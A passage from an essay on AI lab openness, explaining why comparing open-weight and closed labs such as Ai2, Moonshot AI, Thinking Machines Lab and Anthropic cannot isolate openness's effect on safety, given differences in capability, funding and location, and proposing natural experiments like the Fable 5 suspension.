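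Ai2 is the only lab in the table that publishes its training data. Moonshot AI and Thinking Machines Lab release weights but, like the closed labs, keep their data private. Every lab except Safe Superintelligence offers something outsiders can use, so each can learn from how people use it, though OpenAI and Google can observe many more people than Ai2 can.

### Why the comparison cannot isolate openness

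Counting each lab's safety failures or discoveries would not isolate the effect of openness, because these labs also differ in model capability, funding and location, and each of these affects how open they choose to be.

A lab with the strongest model has more to lose by sharing it, and its model could do more harm. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it had abilities that few other models had, whereas Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling partly because stronger open-weight models already existed. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of work on real software, Thinking Machines reports 54.3 per cent for Inkling and 80 per cent for Fable 5. Being weaker made Inkling easier to open, so the gap doesn't show that openness made it weaker. Similarly, if criminals did more damage with a closed model, the reason might be its greater ability rather than its being closed.

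Money affects both safety work and secrecy. Anthropic reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, according to Axios, so it could afford to run long safety assessments and to hold back its best model while selling others. Thinking Machines Lab released its first model only in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026) notes that the company had made headlines over the previous year mostly for its funding and its partnership with Nvidia. A new company may need to release free weights to attract developers. Ai2 is a non-profit, so it doesn't have to keep its methods secret to earn a return for investors.

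Moonshot AI works in China, under different laws from American labs and with less access to advanced American chips. Foreign companies may not want to send confidential data to its servers, and downloading its models lets them avoid this. Open weights could therefore be worth more to Moonshot AI than to an American lab, whatever either company believes about science. Chinese research is also gaining influence. According to Stanford HAI, China produced 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024. Those papers can come from universities as well as companies, so the figure is a poor measure of how openly Chinese labs publish.

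Seven labs are too few to separate so many influences. Suppose, using invented figures, that three open labs find six serious faults per thousand tests of their models and three closed labs find three. If each closed lab also spends ten times as much on safety, either openness or spending could explain the difference. Separating the two would require an open lab that spends heavily on safety, or a closed lab that spends little, with a similar model. The open labs might also have found more faults because outsiders helped them look.

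Comparing releases by a single company removes some of these differences, because the country and many of the staff stay the same. But companies choose which models to open. OpenAI released gpt-oss while keeping stronger models closed, so its open and closed models already differed in ability.

The suspension of Fable 5 is closer to the natural experiments that economists used to study genes and mice, because a government order unexpectedly cut off customers' access. Researchers could compare companies that relied on Fable 5 with similar companies that used other models, before, during and after the suspension, to measure the effects of losing a hosted model, including how much work stopped and how many customers switched to an open-weight model. They would still not know what criminals would have done if Anthropic had released the weights.
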